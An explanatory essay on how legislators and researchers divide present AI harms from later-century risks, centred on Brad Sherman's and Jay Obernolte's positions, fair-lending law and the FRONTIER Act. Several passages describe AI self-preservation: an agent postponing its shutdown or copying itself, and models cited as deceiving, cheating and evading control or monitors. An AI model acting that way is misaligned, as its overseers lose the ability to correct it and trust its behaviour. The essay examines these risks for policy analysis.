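# Near-term AI harms and later-century AI risks: how legislators and commentators separate them, and whether the separation holds

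## What is being separated: present harms and later risks

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) policy commonly sort the dangers of AI into two groups. The first is harms that AI systems already cause. For example, a bank's software wrongly scores a mortgage application, and a family is refused a loan it could have repaid. The second is dangers that people expect from much more capable systems, often several decades from now. The usual example is an AI system that pursues its own aim and that nobody can switch off. The bank can still reverse its decision or pay compensation, but neither remedy would be possible if humanity permanently lost control of AI systems.

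Legislators and commentators use the division between present harms and later risks to decide what to regulate and study first. In a House speech in the Congressional Record's *Issues of the Day* (2023), Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, said that AI will invade privacy and wrongly deny loans, as earlier technologies did, and that his own focus is the second half of the century. Others draw much the same line but start with the present harms. Whether the division is a good one depends on exactly what falls on each side, which the everyday terms leave vague.

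### The basic terms

A *near-term harm* is damage that AI systems already cause, or could soon cause with their current capabilities. Examples include loss of privacy and wrongful loan denials. A *later-century risk* is a danger that someone expects much more capable AI to pose decades from now. The same danger can therefore be a later-century risk to someone who expects it in 2080 but not to someone who expects it in 2030.

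An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Lawmakers use the wider term *catastrophic risk* in statutes on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to cover mass death or very large damage, whether or not anyone expects extinction to follow. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their operators' instructions in ways the operators cannot promptly stop or correct. A loss of control need not be an existential risk, although people often use the first phrase to mean the second. For example, an *AI agent* (an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction) could act this way for a few hours without threatening anyone's survival.

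The mortgage example needs two terms from American discrimination law. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule burdens a protected group more, without sufficient business justification or where a less harmful rule would serve. *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025), a marked-up chapter of the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, gives examples of both. In the disparate-treatment example, a lender offers a credit card with a limit of $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 to older ones. In the disparate-impact example, a lender makes no home loans below $60,000, which shuts out potential minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. The lender need not have intended this effect. AI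 models can produce the same pattern through a *proxy variable*, which is an input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a trait the model does not receive directly.

The legal status of disparate impact is unsettled. Independent Banker's *FDIC removes disparate impact references from exam manual* reports that the FDIC made this change in August 2025 and now looks only for disparate treatment. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 law against discrimination in credit, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect in July, and the parties to one lawsuit against it have until January 2027 to finish their written arguments, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA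 Rule Moves Forward*. But mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under that statute, as the National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories* notes. A refusal by a neutral-looking model may therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on which statute applies and who brings the case, though the harm to the family is the same either way.

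### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the definitions of near-term and long-term issues used by AI ethics researchers and found that they relied on several criteria besides time, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by level of technology, as those that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced.

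The mismatch makes some risks hard to classify. If much more advanced AI arrives in three years, its dangers will be long-term by the technological test and near-term by the calendar. If a present-day system has a side effect that nobody notices until 2070, that side effect belongs to neither category, because society is not grappling with it today and it does not need advanced AI.

In place of the single scale, Prunkl and Whittlestone propose four:

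- capabilities: how advanced the AI has to be for the problem to arise
- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further into the future
- certainty: how well people understand the problem, as against how far they are speculating
- extremity: whether to give priority to impacts that may be particularly large in scale.

All four are matters of degree. The first two are competing interpretations of "term". The other two are not directly about time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as a researcher's motives for choosing one problem over another. These motives conflict. A researcher who wants to work on the largest possible harms may have to accept a good deal of speculation, while one who insists on solid evidence will tend to study harms that are already visible. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be a central cause of the divide between the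 two research communities.

Three cases show how far the scales diverge. Placing a case on them requires assumptions, as Prunkl and Whittlestone concede, and a reader could reasonably place several of these entries differently.

| Case | Capabilities needed | When the impact comes | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused mortgage | Present ones; a simple scoring model is enough | At once for the applicant; effects on wealth and inequality can last for decades | High that such refusals happen, often low for any single refusal | Small for society in one case, large if many lenders rely on similar models |
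| Mass surveillance | Present ones; better AI extends its reach | Now, and for as long as the institutions behind it last | High for the practice, low for its long-run political effects | Whole populations |
| Loss of control | Present agents for a brief failure; far more advanced AI for an irreversible one | In dispute, from "already" to "never" | Reasonable for small failures, low for the largest | From a nuisance to extinction |

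The mortgage example is near-term in its capabilities and mixed on the other dimensions. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the possibility that injustices perpetuated by current algorithmic systems could have lasting, even irreversible, consequences for inequality. They think researchers have neglected such questions partly because the division into near-term and long-term leaves out the long-term effects of present technology. They place most of their own work in this omitted category.

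Surveillance is the hardest case to classify as either a present harm or a later risk, because the technology already exists but its effects may grow for decades. *Re-identification*, the linking of supposedly anonymous data back to a named person, is also possible now, and it lets someone combine several harmless-looking datasets into a revealing one. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) expect the social effects of AI in surveillance, job automation and military use to scale up as capabilities gradually increase. They suggest that present uses of AI could, among other consequences, erode the global legal order as authoritarian states gain relative power. They add that how a society handles its near-term problems affects how vulnerable it is to later dangers. If they are right, a legislator who treats surveillance only as a present harm will overlook some of the later risks. The evidence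 is thin, though, since Stix and Maas argue from plausibility and do not measure any of these effects.

There is some truth in the argument that the two-way sort works because most problems cluster. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that the four dimensions are not independent, and a single refused mortgage is far from the worst case of a runaway machine on most of them. Because these examples are so far apart, they make a persuasive pair, but a division that seems obvious for them is a poor guide to the cases in between.

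### The objection to the words themselves

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make a different complaint, about the labels. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, they argue that the popular picture of two hostile camps, one worried about social harms and the other about human extinction, is a caricature that the vocabulary helps to keep alive. They say "near term" is inaccurate, because bias, inequality and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and can belittle, because it may imply that people who put these problems first are short-sighted. They consider "long term" inaccurate too, because failures of control may cause significant harm within a decade, if they have not done so already, and people who apply the phrase to their own work can seem to be congratulating themselves on their foresight.

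The point about accuracy is correct, but a careful definition can address it. If a near-term harm is defined as one that present capabilities are enough to cause, it can continue for a century and still be near-term. The point about tone is harder to address, because a listener who hears loan discrimination called a "near-term" matter will probably assume it is temporary, whatever the speaker meant.

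Other terms cause more confusion than these two. Bristow and colleagues observe that researchers focused on advanced AI use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, while researchers focused on social harms also use it for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. Two people can therefore argue over whether biased policing is an existential risk when they disagree only about what "existential" means. Similarly, reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased police system is not a safety issue for the people it singles out. The meaning of "privacy" varies too. The glossary in *Views on AI aren't binary* ties it to the loss of control over personal information when developers train AI systems on it. That is a real problem, but most legislators have a broader one in mind. For example, a camera that recognises faces in a railway station intrudes on passengers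 even if no one trains a model on the footage. Bristow and colleagues call their own definitions loose and contested.

### Three claims that travel together

Most people who separate the two groups of risk do more than say the groups differ. They usually make one or more of three claims.

The *timing claim* is that the gravest AI risks belong to later decades. The *familiarity claim* is that near-term harms repeat problems that earlier technologies caused and society knows how to handle. The *priority claim* is that one of the two groups should get attention first. Speakers tend to make these claims in that order, as if each implied the next, but the first doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third.

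Whether the worst dangers of AI are decades away is a separate question from whether its present harms are familiar. The worst dangers could lie in the 2070s even if this decade's harms have no real precedent. It is just as possible that the present harms are familiar and the worst dangers are close. Lenders, for example, discriminated long before they had computers, and that stays true whether uncontrollable AI comes in four years or in sixty.

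The familiarity claim also has two parts, that a problem is old and that it is solved, and the first can be true without the second. Discrimination in lending is plainly an old problem, but it is doubtful that it has been solved. Congress outlawed discrimination in credit in 1974, and more than fifty years later regulators and fair-lending groups are in court over whether the statute covers unintended discrimination at all.

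Even together, the two factual claims do not settle what should come first. People who agree that a grave danger is far off may disagree about whether it can wait or whether preparation is slow and should start now. If a present harm is familiar, some will leave it to the existing agencies, while others will want to spend money there because the remedies are known to work. A priority claim can also be made without relying on either factual claim. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention people who believe that society should help its worst-off members first. Such people are likely to work on social justice however uncertain or extreme the other dangers may be. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years may put its dangers first because they are close, rejecting the timing claim outright. Some speakers also argue that concern about one group distracts from the other, but that is a separate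 factual claim and needs its own evidence.

A 2016 dispute shows how easily the question of when a risk will arrive gets confused with how much priority it deserves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, replied with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the real disagreement as being about how important and tractable work on the problem is today, which a survey about arrival dates could not resolve.

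The same factual premises have supported opposite rankings. Sherman treats the gravest danger as distant and the near harms as old. He says of present-day AI, "we will be able to deal with that tool", and proposes to spend 10 percent of all AI research money on preventing and monitoring for self-awareness, volition and ambition in machines. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, also thought advanced AI was remote, but in 2015 he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and concluded that productive work on the problem was not yet possible. Sherman looks past the near harms because they are familiar, whereas Prunkl and Whittlestone report that some researchers choose present problems because people already understand them fairly well.

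Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, also puts present harms first. In the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he leaves "an army of evil robots" off his list of things to guard against and says that AI that can pierce data privacy is among the things that keep him awake. This goes further than the claim about timing, because he drops the robots rather than placing them later. He is partly closer to Sherman on whether the problem is familiar. Writing in the Ripon Forum, the society's magazine, he compares AI to the revolution that brought the iPhone and the internet, and remarks that technology has so far changed the country in a largely unregulated environment. He thus treats the pattern as an old one, but does not suggest that Congress has learned to manage it.

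Sherman and Ng disagree about the value of working on a technology before it exists. Ng doubted that such work could be useful, while Sherman told the House that it had already squandered at least 23 years.

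## Brad Sherman's speech on the second half of the century

Sherman counted those 23 years from May 2000, when he first spoke to the House about what he calls "engineered intelligence". The phrase covers AI as well as genetic engineering, which he thinks could produce an animal smarter than any human. He returned to the subject in a speech on 28 April 2023. By then Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others had called for a six-month pause in AI research. Two days before the speech, two professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had briefed House members on AI.

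### The argument of April 2023

The part of the speech that deals with AI, as the Congressional Record prints it, comes down to six steps.

1. AI is a tool for now. It has passed the Turing test, in which a person chatting by text cannot tell a computer from a human being. But Sherman thinks it passes by copying human answers from the internet, rather as a parrot would, and he does not expect it to be intelligent in his sense for decades.
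2. People will do harm with this tool, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by mistake. They will invade privacy and wrongly refuse loans.
3. Other technologies did the same kinds of harm over the last hundred years.
4. In the second half of the century AI may become self-aware, and it may have a will and ambition. By ambition he means a desire to survive, perhaps to propagate, and to change the world so as to secure its own survival.
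5. A pause will not prevent this. China will carry on, American companies see large profits, and the private sector will spend little of its money on making AI trustworthy.
6. Ten percent of all the money spent on AI research should therefore go to preventing self-awareness, volition and ambition, and to monitoring for them.

Sherman treats the dangers he places after 2050 as his main subject, whereas politicians who date a danger that late are often politely dismissing it. He gives the near-term harms, privacy and loans, three sentences, says that his focus is on issues "far beyond that", and spends most of what follows on machines and animals that might replace humanity.

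Two of the steps have little support. To show that people can manage AI as a tool, Sherman offers only a comparison with writing, fire, jet travel and the internet. To show that a new kind of intelligence would be dangerous, he points to the Neanderthals, who fared badly when modern humans arrived. That analogy suits his worry about genetic engineering better than his worry about AI, because modern humans had a drive to survive and spread, and Sherman says that computers lack one. He says that if you told the largest computer you planned to unplug it and sell it for parts, it would help you work out the price, whereas even a cockroach objects to being stepped on.

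He counts this indifference as one of two advantages people have over AI. The other is that people are designing it and might understand what they are doing. He doesn't explain how a computer would develop ambition, so his case for monitoring rests only on the possibility that one might. That is a respectable reason for a research programme, since nobody can yet rule the possibility out, but it doesn't explain why the right share is 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

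### From a proposed commission to a clause in the law

Sherman's first speech on the subject came at the end of remarks on trade with China and the World Bank. He told the House that his staff had warned him he would look weird (Congressional Record, 2000). He planned to introduce a bill for a national commission on engineered intelligence, and he compared the problem to nuclear weapons. Einstein and others had alerted President Roosevelt only a few years before the bomb existed, so the science advanced faster than the ethics. Sherman made the comparison again three years later, saying that "the Einsteins out there owe us more" than six years' notice (The Hill, *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?*, 2003).

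By then Sherman had found a bill to work on. In April 2003 the House Science Committee, of which he was a member, held a hearing on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), records a disagreement among the witnesses about near and distant dangers, much like the current one about AI. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and AI pioneer, thought that existing health and environmental regulation, with some strengthening, should be enough for the tiny particles then coming into use, and that the greatest danger was machines that could copy themselves. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, wanted the research money spent on the particles first, because the public might turn against the whole field if regulators handled them badly. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that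 studied advanced nanotechnology, agreed that the particles needed more funding but observed that fear of the distant technology was already spreading to the present one.

At a House Science Committee hearing, Sherman asked when AI would surpass human intelligence. The answers ranged from 25 to 45 years, according to a summary of the hearing. He also praised Colvin's recommendation that 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget go to research on the technology's effects on society.

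When the committee amended the bill on 1 May, it adopted an amendment from Sherman but voted down his attempt to reserve 5 percent of the money. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) reported that he sponsored the amendment, which added the implications of "nonhuman intelligence" to the research on social and ethical concerns. SpaceNews also listed it under his name.

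The House version of the bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2003) report of the 7 May debate, refers to "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence". The final version, which President Bush received later that year, refers instead to the potential use of nanotechnology in enhancing human intelligence and "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" (Congressional Record, 20 November 2003). The House and the Senate negotiated for two months between the two versions. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the committee, credited Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas with championing the provisions on societal concerns, but nobody in the November debate said who had drafted the new words. The clause seems to descend from an amendment that Sherman sponsored, but the evidence does not show that he wrote the clause himself.

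The change of wording also narrowed the subject. "Nonhuman intelligence" would have included the intelligent animals that worried Sherman as much as computers did, but the final clause leaves them out. It covers AI only where nanotechnology contributes to it, and it places no duty on anyone who writes AI software. The federal nanotechnology programme must consider the matter through a research programme, work at its research centres and public discussions. The law also ordered a one-time study of responsible development, including the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, as amended through 2022, still includes the clause and the study. Sherman told the House in 2023 that it had squandered the whole period, so he evidently does not think they achieved much.

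### Dates that moved

Sherman gave his most specific forecast in a 2005 commencement speech at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He quoted it when he spoke there again on 14 June 2026, and *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (Office of Congressman Brad Sherman, 2026) includes that address in full. *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), the text of a speech he updated in 2013, gives another date.

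| When he spoke | What he said | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Genetic engineering could surpass human intelligence within 20, 30 or 50 years; computers may do so "some day" | 2020 to 2050 for genetics, none for AI |
| May 2003 | New levels of intelligence "will not confront us this decade" | After 2010 |
| June 2005 | Computer engineers are roughly three decades from a self-aware computer far beyond human capacity | About 2035 |
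| December 2007, text updated in 2013 | Witnesses in 2003 agreed that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years | About 2028 |
| April 2023 | Engineered intelligence will not affect us until the second half of the century | After 2050 |
| June 2026 | Quotes the 2005 forecast and adds no date of his own | About 2035, if he still holds it |

In the 2007 entry, Sherman presents 25 years as the experts' consensus, but in the summary of the hearing it is only the low end of a range that ran to 45 years.

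More oddly, the date he gave in 2023 is at least 15 years later than the one he gave in 2005, although AI had improved a great deal in between. In 2005 he was predicting when engineers would build a self-aware computer, and in 2023 he was predicting when engineered intelligence of either kind would affect people's lives. A delay between the two could explain only part of the gap, because in 2023 he also said that AI itself would probably not be intelligent for decades.

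Sherman put the danger about 30 years away in 2005 and at least 27 years away in 2023. Because that distance barely changed in 18 years, his forecast looks more like a feeling that the danger is remote than an estimate of when it will arrive. He has since moved toward an earlier date. He did not repeat the "second half of the century" to the UCLA graduates, and his office now cites predictions by Sam Altman of OpenAI and others that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years.

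Sherman has changed his dates but made largely the same recommendation. He told the House in 2003 that it would take more than a decade to work out how to deal with new forms of intelligence. If that is right, the work should begin early whether the danger arrives in 2035 or 2055. The date matters more to his ranking of nearer-term harms below that danger, because the further off it is, the more years people will live with privacy violations and wrongful refusals while Congress concentrates on it.

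### The bill for a "small box"

In the 2026 address, Sherman said he had "recently introduced" the most important legislation he would ever introduce. It would fund research on a monitor that would watch AI for self-awareness, ambition, a survival instinct and self-direction, and prevent them. He calls the monitor a small box on top of the big box, which is AI.

The description fits *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a bill on Sherman's congressional website. The bill would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Sherman consulted Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in developing it. The page gives no bill number, date of introduction or committee action. The best evidence of timing is Sherman's own remark, which implies that he introduced the bill before mid-June 2026, but the bill's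 progress is unclear.

In 2003 Sherman wanted 5 percent of a $2.36 billion programme, or about $118 million over three years. In 2023 he wanted 10 percent of all AI research money, but didn't say whether he meant only federal money. The page on the new bill says it is time to start spending "a few million". That may be a figure of speech, but as a budget it would be far smaller than either of his earlier requests.

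Sherman's reason for seeking federal money has stayed the same. He argues that companies have no financial interest in the problem and that the little research they do concerns "short term and relatively moderate harms such as risks to privacy". He says that virtually nobody is working on truly catastrophic risks, but he gives no figures. The page also cites research in the journal *Nature* on AI models capable of deception and cheating, which is close to the kind of work he says hardly exists. The claim that such work is underfunded is easier to defend, and it would be enough to support his case for federal money.

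### Does danger require self-awareness?

Sherman usually lists self-awareness first, and this is the weakest part of his account of the danger. Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of keeping an online shop running. The agent reads in a staff calendar that someone will shut it down at midnight, after which the shop will go offline. Postponing the shutdown or copying itself to another machine would help the agent do its job. A system that is good at finding ways to reach a goal could take either step without any inner experience or wish to live. It would need only a goal, some grasp of what would obstruct that goal, and the access to act.

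For the same reason, Sherman's example of a computer that helps to price its own parts is poor evidence of safety. The machine has no other job to finish, so shutting it down interferes with nothing. He repeated the point in June 2026, saying that the most powerful computers "don't seem to care if you unplug them". But according to the page on his bill, the models in the *Nature* research were capable of deceiving, cheating and even plotting murder "in furtherance of a single goal". If that summary is accurate, some of the behaviour he fears has already appeared in systems that he still calls tools.

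This objection applies less to Sherman than the word "self-awareness" suggests. In 2023 he explained self-awareness as a system's awareness that it exists, on a planet it can affect. The agent in the shop has something like that, since it represents itself as something people can switch off. Sherman had also separated self-awareness from ambition as early as 2007, when he remarked that his washing machine did not seem to mind being turned off but his pet mouse did. He urged the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to build computers that avoided self-awareness, "or at least ambition". The bill adds self-preservation, self-replication and any other way a system might establish its own goals.

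Part of the objection still stands. The agent in the shop is pursuing the company's goal, so a monitor that looked only for goals the system had invented might miss it. It is also unclear what a monitor would measure. Sherman told the House that the Turing test was no longer valid and that people would need a new one. He had suggested one to The Hill in 2003, when he said that a computer would not be self-aware and ambitious unless it demanded to be paid the minimum wage. A present-day chatbot will make that demand if a user asks it to. Engineers would do better to begin with observable behaviour, such as whether a system copies itself or evades a shutdown. Sherman also suggested monitoring for AI's awareness of being monitored, which belongs among these tests because a system that behaved well only under observation would pass all the others.

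### Where a tool ends and a creature begins

By 2026 Sherman was saying that AI might become a "creature" with its own objectives rather than remain a tool. The properties he lists need not arrive together, so a system may not cross from tool to creature at one particular moment, although the two words suggest that it would. A system could plan over many steps without any representation of itself, or represent itself and have no lasting aims. Neither word describes an AI agent well, because an agent chooses its own intermediate steps, which fire and writing never did, but pursues an end that somebody else set.

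Sherman's speeches contain several cases in between. In 2000 he imagined a thinking machine that was "almost self-aware", and in 2007 he thought that mixtures of biology and computing were the most likely outcome. He has twice rejected the idea that AI is harmless while it stays in a box, arguing that some people would sell out humanity for a good stock tip. If he is right, a system that only answers questions could affect the world through the people who take its advice.

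Sherman could answer that the distinction between a tool and a creature is useful even if the boundary is blurred. The law treats people as adults at 18, although nobody matures overnight. The distinction could mark where the usual remedies stop working. A court can order a lender that misuses a scoring model to pay and to stop. But if a system pursues its own aim and resists correction, fining its owner won't bring it back under control. This is a good reason to treat loss of control as a separate problem, but it doesn't support the claim that the problem belongs after 2050. Sherman predicted in 2007 that engineered intelligence would arrive gradually. If it does, the first weak signs of a creature should appear while most AI is still plainly a tool.

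### Familiar harms and solved harms

Sherman told the House that people had "faced" such harms over the last hundred years, but he did not claim that anyone had ended them. Judging whether the old remedies worked, and whether they would work again on AI, requires looking at the separate histories of credit and privacy, which he did not discuss.

Sherman has described one present harm in a way that does not fit his own comparison. When Patrick McHenry chaired the House Financial Services Committee, Sherman warned at a hearing about software that screens prospective tenants. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, he said it takes away the "human appeal" of dealing face to face with someone over an old conviction or eviction, and leaves the decision to "the computer". Landlords turned people away long before they had computers, but the software removes the applicant's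 chance to explain, which was one of the informal ways to get a bad decision changed.

The same hearing also offered some support for his more relaxed view. A bipartisan group of committee members had reported the week before that existing anti-discrimination laws and other regulations already cover AI systems. If so, Congress may not need a new theory of the harm, and a rule giving every rejected tenant a human review could restore what Sherman thinks they have lost. But Lisa Rice, head of the National Fair Housing Alliance, told the committee that tenant screening often uses data "highly correlated with race". A human reviewer who relies on the same data may repeat the refusal.

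Sherman also raises present harms in committee, and he told the UCLA graduates that AI would make some people billionaires and "more people unemployed" before turning to the threat to the species. A better defence of his ranking than familiarity is that people can usually undo a present harm but could not undo the arrival of a hostile successor. Langdon Winner, a political scientist, told the 2003 hearing that people should prefer technologies whose consequences are reversible. This principle supports Sherman as long as someone actually reverses the smaller harms, but a tenant who never learns that a program rejected her, or why, cannot ask anyone to reconsider the decision.

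## Jay Obernolte and federal policy that put present harms first

Since 2000, Sherman has asked Congress to start work on the distant danger. Federal policy mostly put present harms first, and in 2016 the Obama White House gave a reason for this that went beyond timing.

### The White House report of 2016

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House published after a series of workshops, considered the prospect of general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. The report agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on those concerns, reproduced the passage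 at length in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* but still called the report very promising.

The report reasoned that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about the speculative risks were justified. It said the best way to prepare for those risks was to address the less extreme ones already visible, such as security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities.

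The reasoning holds if the best policy for the next ten years is the same whether or not superintelligent AI will one day threaten humanity. Officials then don't need to know whether it will, and they can set the fears aside without calling them false.

But the premise is only partly true. Security that stops a thief from copying a bank's scoring model would also help to protect a far more dangerous model. Other measures address only one kind of risk, such as a power to halt the training of a model that might evade shutdown, or a rule that gives rejected tenants a human review. The research that the report recommended was also an exception, since it would be hard to justify if the fears were certainly groundless. Bostrom's institute at Oxford sent the White House a list of research topics that it considered ready to start. One was how to build a learning system that has no incentive to resist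 being switched off (interruptibility), a problem that does not have to be solved to stop a lender from discriminating.

The claim was still probably close to right in 2016, because there were no dangerous models for the government to suspend. But it covered only the near to medium term, so someone had to notice when it stopped being true. Researchers had suggested milestones to the White House, such as one robot that could do all routine housework, or a single method that could handle tasks that had previously needed several. Language models that translate, write code and answer legal questions arguably reached the second milestone by 2023.

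President Obama told Wired that if general AI appeared on the horizon over three or five decades, future generations would see it coming and "figure it out". The White House report cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That date was 24 years away, sooner than even the three decades Obama mentioned.

### Obernolte's case in 2023 and 2024

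Obernolte ranked the risks similarly. He has a master's degree in AI and ran a video-game company before entering Congress, so colleagues looked to him when chatbots became a political subject. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, an op-ed for The Hill, Obernolte (2023) set aside the robots of science fiction and described the real risks as more abstract "but still equally concerning". He wanted Congress to begin with the most obvious and immediate problems, above all the data that companies use to train AI.

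Obernolte's remedy was a single federal standard for personal data, which he hoped to see that year. Companies would have to tell customers what they collected and what they might do with it. He expected the same law to help against monopoly, because consumers who controlled their own data could keep a few large firms from hoarding it. He also expected it to help against manipulation, since an app such as TikTok could use AI to learn from personal data how to shape public opinion. He thought this one fairly conventional statute would deal with much of the rest of his list, which helps explain why he put privacy first.

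He had two arguments for leaving the larger fears until later, and he tended to run them together.

One of Obernolte's arguments was about likelihood. In a Washington Post profile from May 2023, which the Press Herald reprinted, he compared chatbots to parrots and said of their understanding, "There is no there, there." Sherman had made the same comparison in the House a few weeks earlier, but he did not conclude that the larger danger could wait.

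Obernolte also argued, in comments to the Post, that nobody can write a protective rule without understanding what it should protect against. In a Fox News interview the week after Musk and others called for a pause, he complained that even these "deep thinkers" did not know exactly what they feared. He asked what bad outcomes a law was supposed to prevent, and why a government agency would handle the matter any better when the issues were so "theoretical and poorly defined".

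The two arguments need different answers, because how likely a danger is doesn't determine how easy it is to define. Engineers write precise rules for dams to withstand floods that they don't expect to see in their lifetimes. Manipulation of public opinion is common but hard to define, because no agreed line separates it from persuasion, yet it was on Obernolte's own list of things to tackle early. His test of definition therefore favours present harms less clearly than he implied.

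A clear definition did not get a law passed, either. The privacy bill had been in development for nearly a decade when Obernolte wrote his op-ed. He told the Post he was "cautiously optimistic" about passing it within the next year or so. In February 2025, he cited data privacy as a warning of what happens when Congress leaves a subject to the states, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025).

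Obernolte also objected to a pause on practical grounds. He told Fox News that unscrupulous developers would ignore it, that China would be unlikely to join, and that the authority to impose one was "really quite limited". These objections would apply even if the danger were both likely and well defined.

### The roadmap and the task force

Senate leaders gave existential risk little attention in 2024. In May, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, issued a bipartisan roadmap for AI legislation after months of briefings with executives, civil society groups and experts. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, existential risk came up only once in the roadmap and its associated material, in a remark that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. The roadmap sent the various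 subjects to the regular committees.

Counting mentions is a crude measure, because a document can discuss biological weapons at length without calling them existential, but the critics also had more substantive objections. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, pointed out that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict uses of AI that could lead to such consequences. In April he and three other senators had proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if Congress waited for concrete harms, because AI develops faster than Congress makes policy.

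Scharre's argument answers Obernolte's demand for a clear definition first. If Congress needs several years to pass a law, it has to start before the danger is plain, and with an imperfect definition. The argument doesn't settle which definition to use, and even people who were worried had trouble with that. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, had signed a public letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Roll Call asked him how to prevent an AI system from giving out instructions for a chemical or biological weapon, he said he and his colleagues were "still gathering data". IBM wanted the government to leave models alone and let the courts hold developers and users liable for harm. That approach works better for a refused mortgage than for a catastrophe after which nobody could sue.

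Obernolte and Lieu led the House's bipartisan task force on AI, which had 24 members and published its report in December 2024. They have kept working together despite their different views of the largest risks. In April 2026 they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which would combine more than 20 earlier proposals, including support for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

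### What the FRONTIER Act would do

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they later divided it into bills for different House committees. They introduced the part about the most capable models on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party.

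The bill's central term is "catastrophic risk", and the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two parts. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of these things:

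- give help that is not publicly available towards making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or act without it in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes no date and does not mention self-awareness. It puts human extinction in the same category as an incident that seriously injures 51 people. A lender's model that wrongly refused a hundred thousand mortgages would fall outside it, whatever the total cost to the families, because the definition does not list refusing a loan.

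The duties depend on how much computing a developer has used and how much money it earns and spends. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Whom it covers | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model; report critical safety incidents |
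| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, both over 36 months | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, both over 36 months | Hire a licensed assessor for continuing review |

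An auditor checks whether a company is following its own plan, which must meet minimum federal requirements. An assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. They are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each.

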